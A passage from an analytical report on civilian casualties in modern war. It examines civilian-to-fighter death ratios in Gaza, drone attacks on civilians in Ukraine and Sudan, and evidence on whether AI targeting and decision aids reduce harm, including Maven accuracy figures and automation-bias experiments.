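| To January 2025: survey, every man aged 18–64 a fighter | 75,200 | 33,000 | 1.3 | 56% |
| To January 2025: survey, army's fighter count | 75,200 | 20,000 | 2.8 | 73% |
| To January 2025: survey, count from Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials | 75,200 | 6,500 | 10.6 | 91% |
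| To May 2025: ministry's toll, Israeli database | 53,000 | 8,900 | 5.0 | 83% |
| To October 2025: toll the Israeli officer accepted, army's fighter count | 70,000 | 22,000 | 2.2 | 69% |
| To October 2025: same toll, higher army count | 70,000 | 25,000 | 1.8 | 64% |

Officials of the two groups gave the 6,500 figure to the Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada in December 2024. They had an incentive to understate their losses.

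Uncounted deaths under the rubble could raise or lower the ratio. Adding 10,000 bodies to the 53,000 would raise the database's ratio from 5.0 to 6.1 if all of them were civilians, or lower it to 2.3 if all were fighters who are also missing from the database. The uncounted dead probably include both families in collapsed houses and fighters in collapsed tunnels.

The ratio also changed during the war. For the renewed offensive from March to September 2025, The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) used ACLED's data to calculate that 94% of those killed were civilians. This is probably too high, because ACLED records deaths more reliably than it identifies which of the dead were fighters.

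For the war as a whole, a range of 3 to 7 civilians killed for each fighter seems fair, which would make civilians about 75% to 88% of the dead. The lower end allows for the database having missed a third of the dead fighters, and the upper end allows for the ministry having missed many civilians.

### Is that low for city fighting?

Israel's defenders say that even a ratio of 2 would be good for a war in a crowded territory against an enemy in tunnels. An article from ICGS puts the ratio at between 1 and 1.7, partly by excluding deaths unrelated to the fighting, and calls it the lowest known for any urban war. HR Voices' *How Social Media Got Hamas Casualty Figures Wrong* similarly divides the ministry's toll of over 70,000 into 25,000 fighters, 36,000 civilians, 11,000 natural deaths, 4,000 deaths from fighting among Gazans and 1,000 errors, though these add up to 77,000. The survey also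 undercuts the argument about natural deaths, because it counted violent deaths separately and still found far more than the ministry had.

Some of the dead were not killed by Israeli fire. The Jerusalem Post reports army evidence that about 13% of Palestinian rockets misfired in the early months of the war, and that Hamas executed opponents. No official has estimated how many people died in these ways.

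Whether the ratio is low depends on the comparison. Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which tracks wars worldwide, told +972 Magazine that since 1989 civilians had made up a larger share of the dead only in Srebrenica, in Rwanda and in Russia's siege of Mariupol. But she added that similar shares appear when researchers single out one city or battle from a wider war. Gaza is small and mostly urban, so Mosul or Mariupol is a fairer comparison than a whole country. Nobody has a reliable count of the dead fighters in Mosul either, so calling Gaza's ratio the "lowest known" means very little.

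### What the bombs contributed

Israel's air force has long had guided bombs, but it also used unguided ones in Gaza. In December 2023, CNN reported a US intelligence assessment that 40% to 45% of the 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used there were unguided. That puts the guided share at 55% to 60%, about the same as in Afghanistan in 2001–02 and well below the share in the war against Islamic State. A US official told CNN that Israeli pilots dropped the unguided bombs while diving, which makes them land closer to the target.

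The ministry's toll in early December was about 16,000. If two civilians died for each fighter, as the army claimed at the time, that is about 370 civilian deaths per 1,000 munitions. Using the civilian share in the database, it is about 460. The comparable figure for the war against Islamic State was 67 to 109. The Gaza rate includes deaths from artillery and tanks, so it overstates the rate for bombs alone, but artillery and tanks also fired heavily on Mosul and Raqqa.

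Bomb size probably mattered too. An analysis on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information site, suggests that larger bombs are one reason strikes killed more people than in Israel's earlier wars in Gaza. CNN found more than 500 craters over 12 m wide from the first month of the war, consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. A bomb of that size can destroy several houses in Gaza's refugee camps, whether or not it is guided. Large guided bombs can also reach tunnels that small ones can't, so commanders had a military reason to use them.

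+972 Magazine reported that after 7 October 2023 the Israeli army allowed up to 20 expected civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026) quotes an Israeli veteran who objected in October 2026 to authorising "the potential killing of 300 civilians" while telling the public that the army had done all it could. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US threshold for higher approval was 30 expected civilian deaths. *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023) concluded from a strike on the Jabalia refugee camp that Israel's tolerance for civilian deaths was several times that of the United States in the war against Islamic State. Airwars estimates that the strike, on 31 October 2023, killed 126 to 143 civilians, including 69 children.

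In the earlier model of a strike, a limit of 20 bystander deaths for one junior fighter allows b/k, the number of bystanders killed per fighter, to reach 20 even with perfect intelligence and a perfect bomb. The Israeli military also used software, including systems called Lavender and the Gospel, to propose targets. More targets under looser limits meant more strikes at a high b/k.

### October 2023 beside Mosul and Raqqa

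Airwars compared the first 25 days of the Gaza war with its records of earlier campaigns, which it compiled by the same method. By August 2024, it had published 606 incidents from those days and had about 200 more to finish.

| Airwars' minimum counts | Gaza, 7–31 October 2023 | Iraq, March 2017 | Raqqa, four months of 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilians killed | 5,139 | 1,470 | 2,556 |
| Incidents that killed 20 or more | 65 | 26 | not given |
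| Incidents in which a child died | 63% of fatal incidents | 30% (whole Mosul battle) | 31% |

Before Gaza, the deadliest month in Airwars' archive was March 2017, at the height of the battle for Mosul. Gaza had three and a half times as many deaths in a shorter time. The pace of bombing explains part of this. Israel said it dropped 6,000 bombs in the first week, or over 850 a day, while the US-led coalition never dropped more than 500 in a day at Raqqa.

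Airwars' numbers don't clearly support its view that the first month in Gaza was also deadlier per strike than any earlier campaign. In Gaza, 551 fatal incidents killed at least 5,139 civilians, or 9.3 per incident. For March 2017, Airwars gives 85 fatal incidents, which would mean 17 civilians killed per incident. That could be too high, because its figures for that month may mix sets of incidents with and without disputed attribution. However, ReliefWeb's analysis also found death rates in Mosul and in the 2016 bombing of Aleppo about twice that of Gaza. The comparison of child deaths is also unreliable, because Airwars had names for 90% of the victims in Gaza and only 4% in Mosul.

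The change is much clearer in comparison with Israel's earlier wars in Gaza. Action on Armed Violence counted an average of 10.1 civilians killed per fatal air strike in the opening weeks of the 2023 war, far more than in 2014, according to Arab News' *Rate of civilian deaths from Israeli airstrikes surges in latest conflict* (2023). In *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios*, women and girls were 15% of the dead in 2008–09, 13% in 2012, 22% in 2014, 25% in 2021 and 43% in the first three weeks of the 2023 war. *A demographic assessment of the impact of the war* reports that the share of women and children fell as the death toll rose, so October 2023 is a poor guide to the whole war.

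Airwars found public evidence of a dead militant in only 26 of the 606 incidents. Those 26 killed at least 522 civilians and between 32 and 60 militants, or 9 to 16 civilians for each militant. This ratio is too high because Airwars leaves out strikes that killed only militants. The count of 26 may be too low because families had good reason not to disclose that a son belonged to Hamas. But the 26 incidents killed an average of 20 civilians each, as one would expect if planners were working close to a limit of about that size.

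Many of these bombs hit their targets. The Israeli military released more than 600 video clips of its strikes in the first month to show how precise they were. Airwars matched some of the clips to reports from the ground and found 17 incidents in which at least 448 civilians had died, 204 of them children. Extended families had often gathered in whichever relative's home seemed safest, so one accurate strike could kill three generations.

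### Too many changes at once

The wars of 2021 and 2023 come close to a natural experiment, because the same air force fought the same enemy over the same streets. But in 2023 Israel's aim changed from weakening Hamas to destroying it, commanders raised the limits on civilian deaths, and Israel invaded on the ground. The bombing was heavier, a large share of it was unguided, and displaced people crowded into the buildings that were left. Each of these changes would raise civilian deaths, and they all happened within days or weeks of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

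The Gaza war can't show whether guided bombs spare civilians. Supporters of precision weapons can blame the unguided bombs for civilian deaths, while skeptics can argue that the guided ones were often the large bombs that brought down whole apartment blocks. Settling this would take a record of which bomb hit which building and who died there, and Israel has published no reliable data on its munitions.

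The period since the ceasefire is another partial test, because the aircraft and missiles are the same but strikes are far fewer and crews have more time to plan them. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* reported about 420 fighters killed by July 2026 and said that fighters were probably at least half of the dead. AP's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000* (2026) reported nearly 1,000 deaths since the ceasefire by mid-June. Together, these figures make fighters about 42% of the dead, a ratio of 1.4 civilians per fighter. In September the army said that the ratio had fallen below 1, with about 550 fighters dead, according to The Yeshiva World's *IDF REVEALS*. But if deaths had continued at the spring's rate, the total would have been about 1,300 by then, and the ratio still about 1.4.

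Even a ratio of 1.4 is lower than the two to three that the army claimed for the war itself, so by the army's figures the ratio fell when it bombed less. The fighter counts again come from the army, and nobody outside it has checked them. In January 2026 Israeli officers said they were still working out how many of the 70,000 dead were fighters, and gave no date for publishing the result.

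## Short-range drones in Ukraine and Sudan

Crews over Mosul and Gaza killed many families they could not see. Operators of short-range drones, which are small, cheap aircraft flown from up to about 30 km away, have a much better view. The most common kind in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which its operator steers into the target while watching live video. Others drop a grenade or mortar shell from above. In *Deadly Drones* (2025), the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) writes that a drone can put an explosive through the windscreen of a fast-moving car.

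If poor aim and a poor view were the main reasons why strikes kill civilians, these drones should kill very few.

### The UN count in Ukraine

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) counts only casualties it has verified, through site visits, interviews and published footage, so its totals are minimums. The yearly figures below come from HRMMU's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), the half-year figures from Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026), July's from Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*, and October's from HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

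| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Injured | Share of all civilian casualties | Share of all civilian deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 16% | 11% |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 26% | 23% |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | 30% | 30% |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 27% | 25% |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 19% | 18% |

The eight months of 2026 in the table add up to 597 deaths, already more than in all of 2025. July had the highest toll from short-range drones of any month since the invasion began. The toll was lower in October. HRMMU thinks a temporary local ceasefire near Oleshky, across the river from the southern city of Kherson, may partly explain the fall in casualties around Kherson. During the ceasefire, the monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in Kherson region, only from mines.

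Up to April 2025, 89% of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones were in territory held by Ukraine's government, where the attackers were Russian. The other 11%, 61 killed and 282 injured, were in Russian-occupied territory. In January 2025 the shares were 95% and 5%, according to UN Geneva (2025). In occupied areas too, drones hit cars, buses and ambulances that showed no sign of military use.

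The true gap is probably smaller, because the UN has no access to the Russian side. In October 2026 it verified 12 civilian deaths from all weapons in occupied territory, while statements by Russian officials add up to at least 90 deaths there and 59 in Russia. If all of them were civilians killed by Ukrainian fire, Ukrainian attacks caused 29% of the month's civilian deaths, compared with 3% in the verified figures. Nobody has a similar upper estimate for short-range drones alone.

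### Few deaths per attack, millions of drones

A grenade or a small mortar shell kills few people at a time. By April 2025, HRMMU had documented at least 237 short-range drone attacks on civilian cars and buses that killed or injured someone. These attacks killed 99 people and injured 469, or about 0.4 deaths and two injuries per attack. Air attacks in Iraq that killed any civilians killed 17 on average, though that figure leaves out attacks that only injured people. Even a small charge can kill or injure many people in a crowded space. In April 2025, a drone hit a bus taking miners and plant workers to their shift in Marhanets, killing ten people and injuring 57.

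The total is high because there are so many drones. Ukraine's defence ministry bought 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, up from thousands in 2023, and put the country's production capacity for 2025 at 4.5 million. Russia's numbers are less clear. If its forces launched a million drones in 2025, and if those drones caused nearly all of that year's 577 deaths, they killed about one civilian for every 1,700 drones. More than 99.9% of the drones would then have killed no civilian, but that figure would not measure how careful the operators were, since many drones crash, lose their signal or hit trenches.

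### What the operators could see

HRMMU's staff reviewed more than 100 videos from Russian FPV drones in Kherson region that pro-Russian social media channels had posted. Operators scanned wide areas, then homed in on moving cars, sometimes apparently the first one they saw. They followed buses along their regular routes and dropped munitions through the ventilation window in the roof. Near Kherson, a 68-year-old man noticed a drone following his car, got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and put up his hands, but the operator dropped a shell on him. In Kharkiv region, an operator wounded a couple in their sixties who were gathering hay, then dropped a second munition on them as they lay on the ground.

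An artillery crew could not have picked out that man or checked whether the couple were still alive. In both cases the operator's accuracy and clear view made the attack on civilians possible. If operators treat every moving person as a target, better cameras and more accurate drones help them find and hit more civilians.

Some of these attacks may have been mistakes. HRMMU saw footage of uniformed people, some of them armed, using unmarked cars on the Ukrainian side, and found that Russian soldiers had used civilian cars and clothes on the Russian side. About two thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones were men, compared with 50% to 55% for other weapons in Kherson region. HRMMU suggests that operators may have assumed that men were soldiers. Men may also spend more time outdoors and on the road, where drone operators find targets. But mistaking civilians for soldiers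 doesn't easily explain the attacks on people in their gardens or on ambulances, which drones hit at least 29 times in government-held areas. About a third of the casualties were over 60.

These videos can also distort the combatant count. An official from a village near Kherson told the monitors that a drone killed a 71-year-old man as he walked down the street. The attackers posted the video and wrote that they had killed a Ukrainian soldier. Anyone counting dead soldiers from such posts would move him from C to K, making the ratio look better than it was.

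### The Commission's findings on Kherson

The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a separate body set up by the UN Human Rights Council, examined whether the attacks around Kherson were deliberate. According to the Kyiv Independent, it interviewed 91 people, among them survivors and local officials, and studied over 300 videos and more than 600 posts on Telegram. UN Geneva (2025) reported that the attacks began in July 2024 and struck Kherson city and 16 other localities along more than 100 km of the Dnipro river. The attacks killed roughly 150 civilians, according to JURIST's *UN investigators*.

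In *They are hunting us* (2025), the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of attacking civilians and murder as a crime against humanity, and that the primary purpose of the attacks was to spread terror. A crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so the Commission had to establish a pattern across the strikes. Drone operators had used the same methods in the same area for months, and the Commission took this as proof that someone had planned and directed the attacks as part of a state policy. UN News (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Commission extended the finding to over 300 km of the river across three regions, and added forcible transfer of population because the attacks aimed to drive people out of their homes.

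Russia denies deliberately targeting civilians, according to The Star's *Civilian casualties in Ukraine up sharply in 2025, UN monitor says* (2026). HRMMU, a little more cautious than the Commission, called the attacks "consistent with a policy" of targeting any person or vehicle in certain areas. Some of the channels that posted the videos had declared parts of Kherson region a "red zone" where anything that moved was a target, but HRMMU could not establish who ran the channels or whether they spoke for the Russian army.

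The footage is strong evidence that many attacks were deliberate, because it shows what the operators saw before they struck. It cannot be used to estimate how often Russian operators attack civilians, because people post the hits they are proud of, while videos of ordinary attacks on trenches and trucks, or of abandoned attacks, are mostly not published.

### Sudan and other wars

Sudan's army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. Drones killed over 1,000 civilians there in the first five months of 2026, according to a UN count reported by the Associated Press (Magdy, 2026, *Drone strikes killed over 1,000 civilians in Sudan in 5 months*). That is about 200 a month, compared with 70 a month for short-range drones in Ukraine in the first half of the year. From January to April, drones caused more than 80% of the civilian deaths the UN documented in Sudan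 (JURIST, 2026, *Drones now leading cause of civilian deaths in Sudan*). The true share may be lower, since a drone strike on a town market leaves more witnesses than a killing on a rural road.

The UN's figures for Sudan cover drones of every size, and both sides fly aircraft far larger than an FPV drone, with heavier bombs. Drones have often hit crowded places. In mid-February, strikes in four states killed at least 57 civilians in two days, including 15 children, and the UN human rights office described a pattern of attacks on markets, health facilities and schools. On 4 March a drone hit a market and a hospital in Al-Muglad, in West Kordofan, and killed at least 50 people. JURIST's *Drones strike civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern* reports that strikes hit markets in two other towns three days later, and that drone attacks attributed to the army killed at least 152 civilians in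 West Kordofan alone.

Deaths per attack are much higher in such places than on the roads around Kherson. *Tragedy in the Crosshairs* (2026), an article in ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, cites a count of more than 943 civilians killed in at least 50 drone incidents in six African countries between November 2021 and November 2024, or about 19 per incident.

It is harder to tell what the attackers in Sudan intended. Fighters also buy food and fuel in markets, and a commander may have been targeting one of them. But a bomb that accurately hits a busy market kills shoppers whether the commander meant to kill them or didn't care.

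McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) looked for common patterns in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a November report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation. They found that drones had become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of the six. Forces were striking faster and at a wider range of targets, with weaker checks on each one. More than 100 states and dozens of armed groups now have drones. The authors blame some of the harm on deliberate attacks on civilians, and some on poor planning and overly broad ideas of what counts as a military target. They chose the six because the council works there, so these are unusually bad cases. A weapon can also become the largest cause of deaths just because armies use it more.

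Syed, Bryant and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* that the Israeli army's small drones have intensified harm to civilians in Gaza instead of reducing it. They draw on medical scans and forensic analysis of patients whom Syed, an emergency doctor, treated there. Such evidence can show what hit a person and where, but not that harm rose overall, which depends on how many strikes there were and what soldiers would have used without the drones.

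### Did drones replace something worse?

The strongest argument for short-range drones is that they took over work that artillery used to do. A shell that misses a trench by 100 m can land on a house, while a drone with a grenade usually harms only what it hits. Replacing shells with drones should therefore reduce harm to people who live near the front.

HRMMU's yearly totals allow a rough check. Subtracting the casualties caused by short-range drones and long-range weapons leaves those caused by everything else, mainly artillery, aerial bombs and mines.

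| Civilians killed or injured in Ukraine | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-range drones | 1,754 | 3,865 | +2,111 |
| Missiles and long-range drones | 3,100 | 5,125 | +2,025 |
| Everything else | 6,372 | 5,666 | −706 |
| All weapons | 11,226 | 14,656 | +3,430 |

In 2025, casualties from other weapons used near the front fell by about one for every three added by short-range drones. Deaths from drones rose by 351, while deaths from the other weapons fell by 76. Drones may therefore have replaced some shelling, but they added much more harm than they removed. Russia may have attacked harder that year, and its guns might have killed more people without drones, but shelling continued. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that artillery and rockets killed 43 civilians near the front and injured 165 in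 December 2025, compared with 58 killed and 256 injured by short-range drones. Casualties from the other weapons may also have fallen partly because people had fled the drones and were no longer there to be hit.

Live video also lets an operator call off an attack at the last moment, which a gunner cannot do once a shell is fired. Some operators surely do this, but nobody has published a count of such cases, and the people spared will often never know.

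The ratio itself may be very low. Just Security's *Drones Are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* cites estimates that drones have caused roughly 70% of Russian losses since 2022. Neither army publishes full figures, but observers believe the war has killed or injured hundreds of thousands of soldiers. If 200,000 Russian soldiers had been killed or injured by April 2025, an invented and probably low figure, drones would account for 140,000 of them. By then, HRMMU had verified 343 civilian casualties from short-range drones in occupied territory, or about one for every 400 soldiers. If the true civilian number were ten times higher, there would still be only about one for every 41 soldiers.

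The same reasoning works for Russian drones, which had killed or injured about 2,690 civilians in government-held territory by that date. If they had also killed or injured 27,000 Ukrainian soldiers, the casualty ratio would be 0.1 civilians per soldier, and the real number of soldiers is probably larger. That ratio would be lower than in most air wars since 1991, even though Russian operators were hunting civilians around Kherson. The front is full of soldiers and most civilians have left, so almost any weapon that armies use there in large numbers will have a low ratio, even if they also use it to systematically murder civilians.

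A fair comparison of civilian casualty ratios for drones and artillery would require data on military deaths by weapon, from both sides, for the same stretch of front. It would also require the number of drones launched and the number of attacks that operators called off. The two armies could supply much of this data because FPV drone operators watch nearly every attack on video. Russian channels have released the clips that suited them, and no footage from Ukrainian drones over occupied territory was public when HRMMU prepared its 2025 study.

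## Tests and experiments on AI in targeting

Many of the drone operators around Kherson could see that they were attacking civilians. Advocates of AI in targeting are instead thinking of attackers who want to spare civilians but kill them by mistake, and they argue that software can notice what tired, hurried or frightened people miss.

### The argument that AI will spare civilians

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which the US government presented at UN talks on autonomous weapons that April, claims five benefits: munitions that disarm themselves, commanders who know more about where civilians are, better estimates of a strike's effects, weapons that find and follow their targets automatically, and less need to fire quickly in self-defence. It urges other governments to encourage the technology instead of banning it.

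The argument that better weapons technology protects civilians rests partly on evidence about guidance. US aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This shows the value of accuracy against a target that nobody could mistake for something else. The newer part of the argument, about AI, holds only if soldiers often kill civilians because they lack information, software can supply that information, machines will decide better than people under pressure, and commanders will use the improvement to protect civilians.

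CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* draws on more than 2,000 incidents, which its analysts sorted into 12 pathways to harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that in most of the cases it reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm civilians.

Software can supply some of the missing information because drones record far more video than people can watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, describes a raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) makes a similar case for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, as long as they only supplement human analysts. But software can't detect people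 the video doesn't show, such as a family inside a house filmed from above.

The best-known advocate of machine decisions is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, and that it feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. He expects robots to make mistakes, but thinks they could eventually break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do. His argument fits checkpoints and ambushes, where frightened soldiers have seconds to decide, better than it fits planned air strikes. The analysts who mistook Basim Razzo's home in Mosul for a headquarters were not under fire and had time to watch it.

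The fourth condition is the weakest. US officials argued that careful targeting also makes military sense, because indiscriminate force wastes resources. Lewis and Ilachinski want armies to use AI to protect civilians, but they doubt that armies will. They write that armies bought guided weapons to hit targets more effectively, and they see no military choosing equipment for its value in reducing civilian harm. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson that "people always say it will save lives" without specifying how.

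### Finding, checking and warning

AI could save lives in targeting in several very different ways. Software can search video, phone records or satellite images for people and objects to attack, check a target that people have already chosen, or warn a crew that civilians are nearby. In the earlier model of a strike, N is the number of strikes, m is the fraction that hit a wrong target, and b is the number of bystanders killed in each correct strike.

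| Use of the software | What it mainly changes | Result of a false alarm | Result of a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding targets | N, and m for better or worse | A civilian becomes a possible target | A fighter goes unnoticed |
| Checking targets | m | A delay, or a lost chance to hit a real target | The wrong strike goes ahead, as it would have without the software |
| Warning of civilians | b | A delay, or a lost chance to hit a real target | Bystanders die, as they would have without the software |

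Only AI that checks targets or warns of civilians directly addresses misidentified targets and unseen bystanders. Its mistakes also do less harm to civilians, unless crews come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that nobody is there. AI that finds targets can help civilians if it replaces worse intelligence, but it can also give commanders more places to bomb.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose four initial tools for checking or warning. One would monitor the edges of the scene for people entering the target area, because drone operators often zoom in on the target just before firing. Another would compare recent images with those planners used for the collateral damage estimate and flag changes, such as extra cars beside a house. A third would detect when a surveillance crew has lost the vehicle it was following and picked up a civilian one instead. The last would recognise protective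 symbols such as the red cross and red crescent, which are hard to see through an infrared camera. Australia's armed forces have run field experiments on this last tool with encouraging results.

The first tool would probably prevent only a small part of the harm. In the Pentagon's files, people who walked in after the weapon's release were a common problem but a small share of the casualties. A warning at that stage helps only if the crew can still steer the weapon away. At the sites Azmat Khan visited, most of the casualties came from strikes in which planners had failed to detect civilians, many of them indoors. Comparing images could sometimes reveal these civilians by showing washing on a line or a newly parked car, but a family in hiding may leave no such sign.

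Lewis and Ilachinski also conclude that several of these tools might have helped prevent the 2021 Kabul strike. But the children were outside the video frame, so the crew would have needed a second camera as well as a better algorithm. Software trained to look for suspicious behaviour might also have repeated the analysts' mistake about the car.

### Why an accurate system can flag thousands of civilians

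Software that looks for fighters has to pick out a minority, because most people in almost any place are civilians. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A city has one million adults, and 30,000 of them are fighters. A system catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so 26% of the people on its list are civilians. If p is the proportion of fighters in the population, t the proportion of fighters the system catches and f the proportion of civilians it wrongly flags, then

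civilian share of those flagged = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + t·p]

The system is right about 98.7% of the adults, which sounds excellent. But a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 97%.

| Invented case, one million adults | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 fighters, catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
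| Catches 99% of fighters | 29,700 | 9,700 | 25% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1% | 27,000 | 970 | 3% |
| Looser cut-off: catches 95%, wrongly flags 3% | 28,500 | 29,100 | 51% |
| Original system, but only 3,000 fighters | 2,700 | 9,970 | 79% |

Wrongly flagging fewer civilians improves the list far more than catching more fighters, which hardly helps. Most such systems give each person a score, and the cut-off that commanders choose matters just as much. Loosening the cut-off in the example adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians to the list, or about 13 civilians for every extra fighter. The list also gets worse as a war goes on if many fighters die or flee while the civilians stay.

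The shares of civilians and combatants on a list can differ from the shares killed, because analysts can remove names and a strike on a real fighter can also kill his family. But if an army killed everyone on the first list and nobody else, it would kill 0.36 civilians per combatant, even with perfectly accurate bombs.

The same software can look nearly flawless where most vehicles are military. If 900 of the 1,000 vehicles near a front line were military, it would flag 810 military vehicles and one civilian one. A good record against tanks on a battlefield is therefore weak evidence of how the system would do in a city. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes similar reasoning among US planners, who expect to accept more errors at sea, where most civilian ships would have had time to leave.

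The proportion of wrong targets also matters for checking tools. Suppose commanders approve 1,000 targets and 30 are wrong, close to the rate that Khan and Gopal's survey suggests for strikes that killed civilians after a misidentification. A tool that catches 80% of the wrong targets and questions 5% of the right ones raises about 73 alarms, of which 24 are justified. Crews might learn to ignore alarms that are false two times in three. But each false alarm requires only another look, and the 24 justified alarms could prevent 24 strikes on the wrong people.

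### How accurate image recognition has been

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the first version fielded correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. The team had trained it on thousands of hours of archived video, but the area where it was used had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that did not appear in that video. After six updates in about eight days, it was right about 80% of the time.

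Kraus cites a worse figure from Manson's book, that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The two figures may measure different things, namely how many real objects the software labeled correctly and how many of its detections were wrong. With 100 real objects in view, software could label 60 correctly and also draw 80 boxes around bushes and shadows, so that 57% of its 140 boxes were wrong. A single "accuracy" figure often obscures this difference, which mattered most in the invented city.

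Bloomberg reported in 2024, in an article carried by Nordot, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and that Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. Manson says that in early 2022 the software was unprepared for snow or tanks in Ukraine, and that engineers gathered new images and retrained it overnight. Lewis and Ilachinski cite a much higher figure, 92%, from Chinese research on recognising US military aircraft on runways. But this is an easy test, because the aircraft are large, distinctively shaped and in plain view.

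Image recognition has improved quickly, so these scores are out of date, and today's systems are probably much better. Recent information covers procedures more than error rates. In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency describes formal evaluation criteria and two accredited models, one of them from Maven. Accreditation means a model met the agency's standard, but outsiders would need the rates of misses and false alarms to judge the risk to civilians. In March 2026 Manson said that target recognition on board US drones had not succeeded. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but engineers struggled to fit it to many kinds of drone, and algorithms arrived late.

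Even perfect image recognition could identify a tank but could not distinguish a fighter in ordinary clothes from other men by appearance. At Razzo's house, the footage was accurate, but the analysts drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### People deciding with machine advice

A person normally approves each strike, so the results also depend on how people treat the software's advice. Researchers distinguish automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's good advice. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated identification systems of Patriot missile batteries helped cause the loss of two friendly aircraft and three deaths. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat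 system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each picture and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of the real rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

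People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with somewhat more knowledge and experience of AI, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Confidence in their own ability also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

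These differences are modest, and changing an answer is not always a mistake, since the advice was often correct. The task was also very hard for participants, who averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is only guessing does no worse by following a machine, so the experiment is better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who relies on it too much.

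In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%. The researchers report 3.9% and 9.0% because they count all the easier rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. These figures are almost the same in their statistical model, which adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

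This result is encouraging, but it may not be an effect of military training. The cadets volunteered, had grown up with better AI than the public sample had seen in 2022, and were much better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77% in the practice trials against the public's 52%. Adjusting for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more open to good advice. The 45% figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524).

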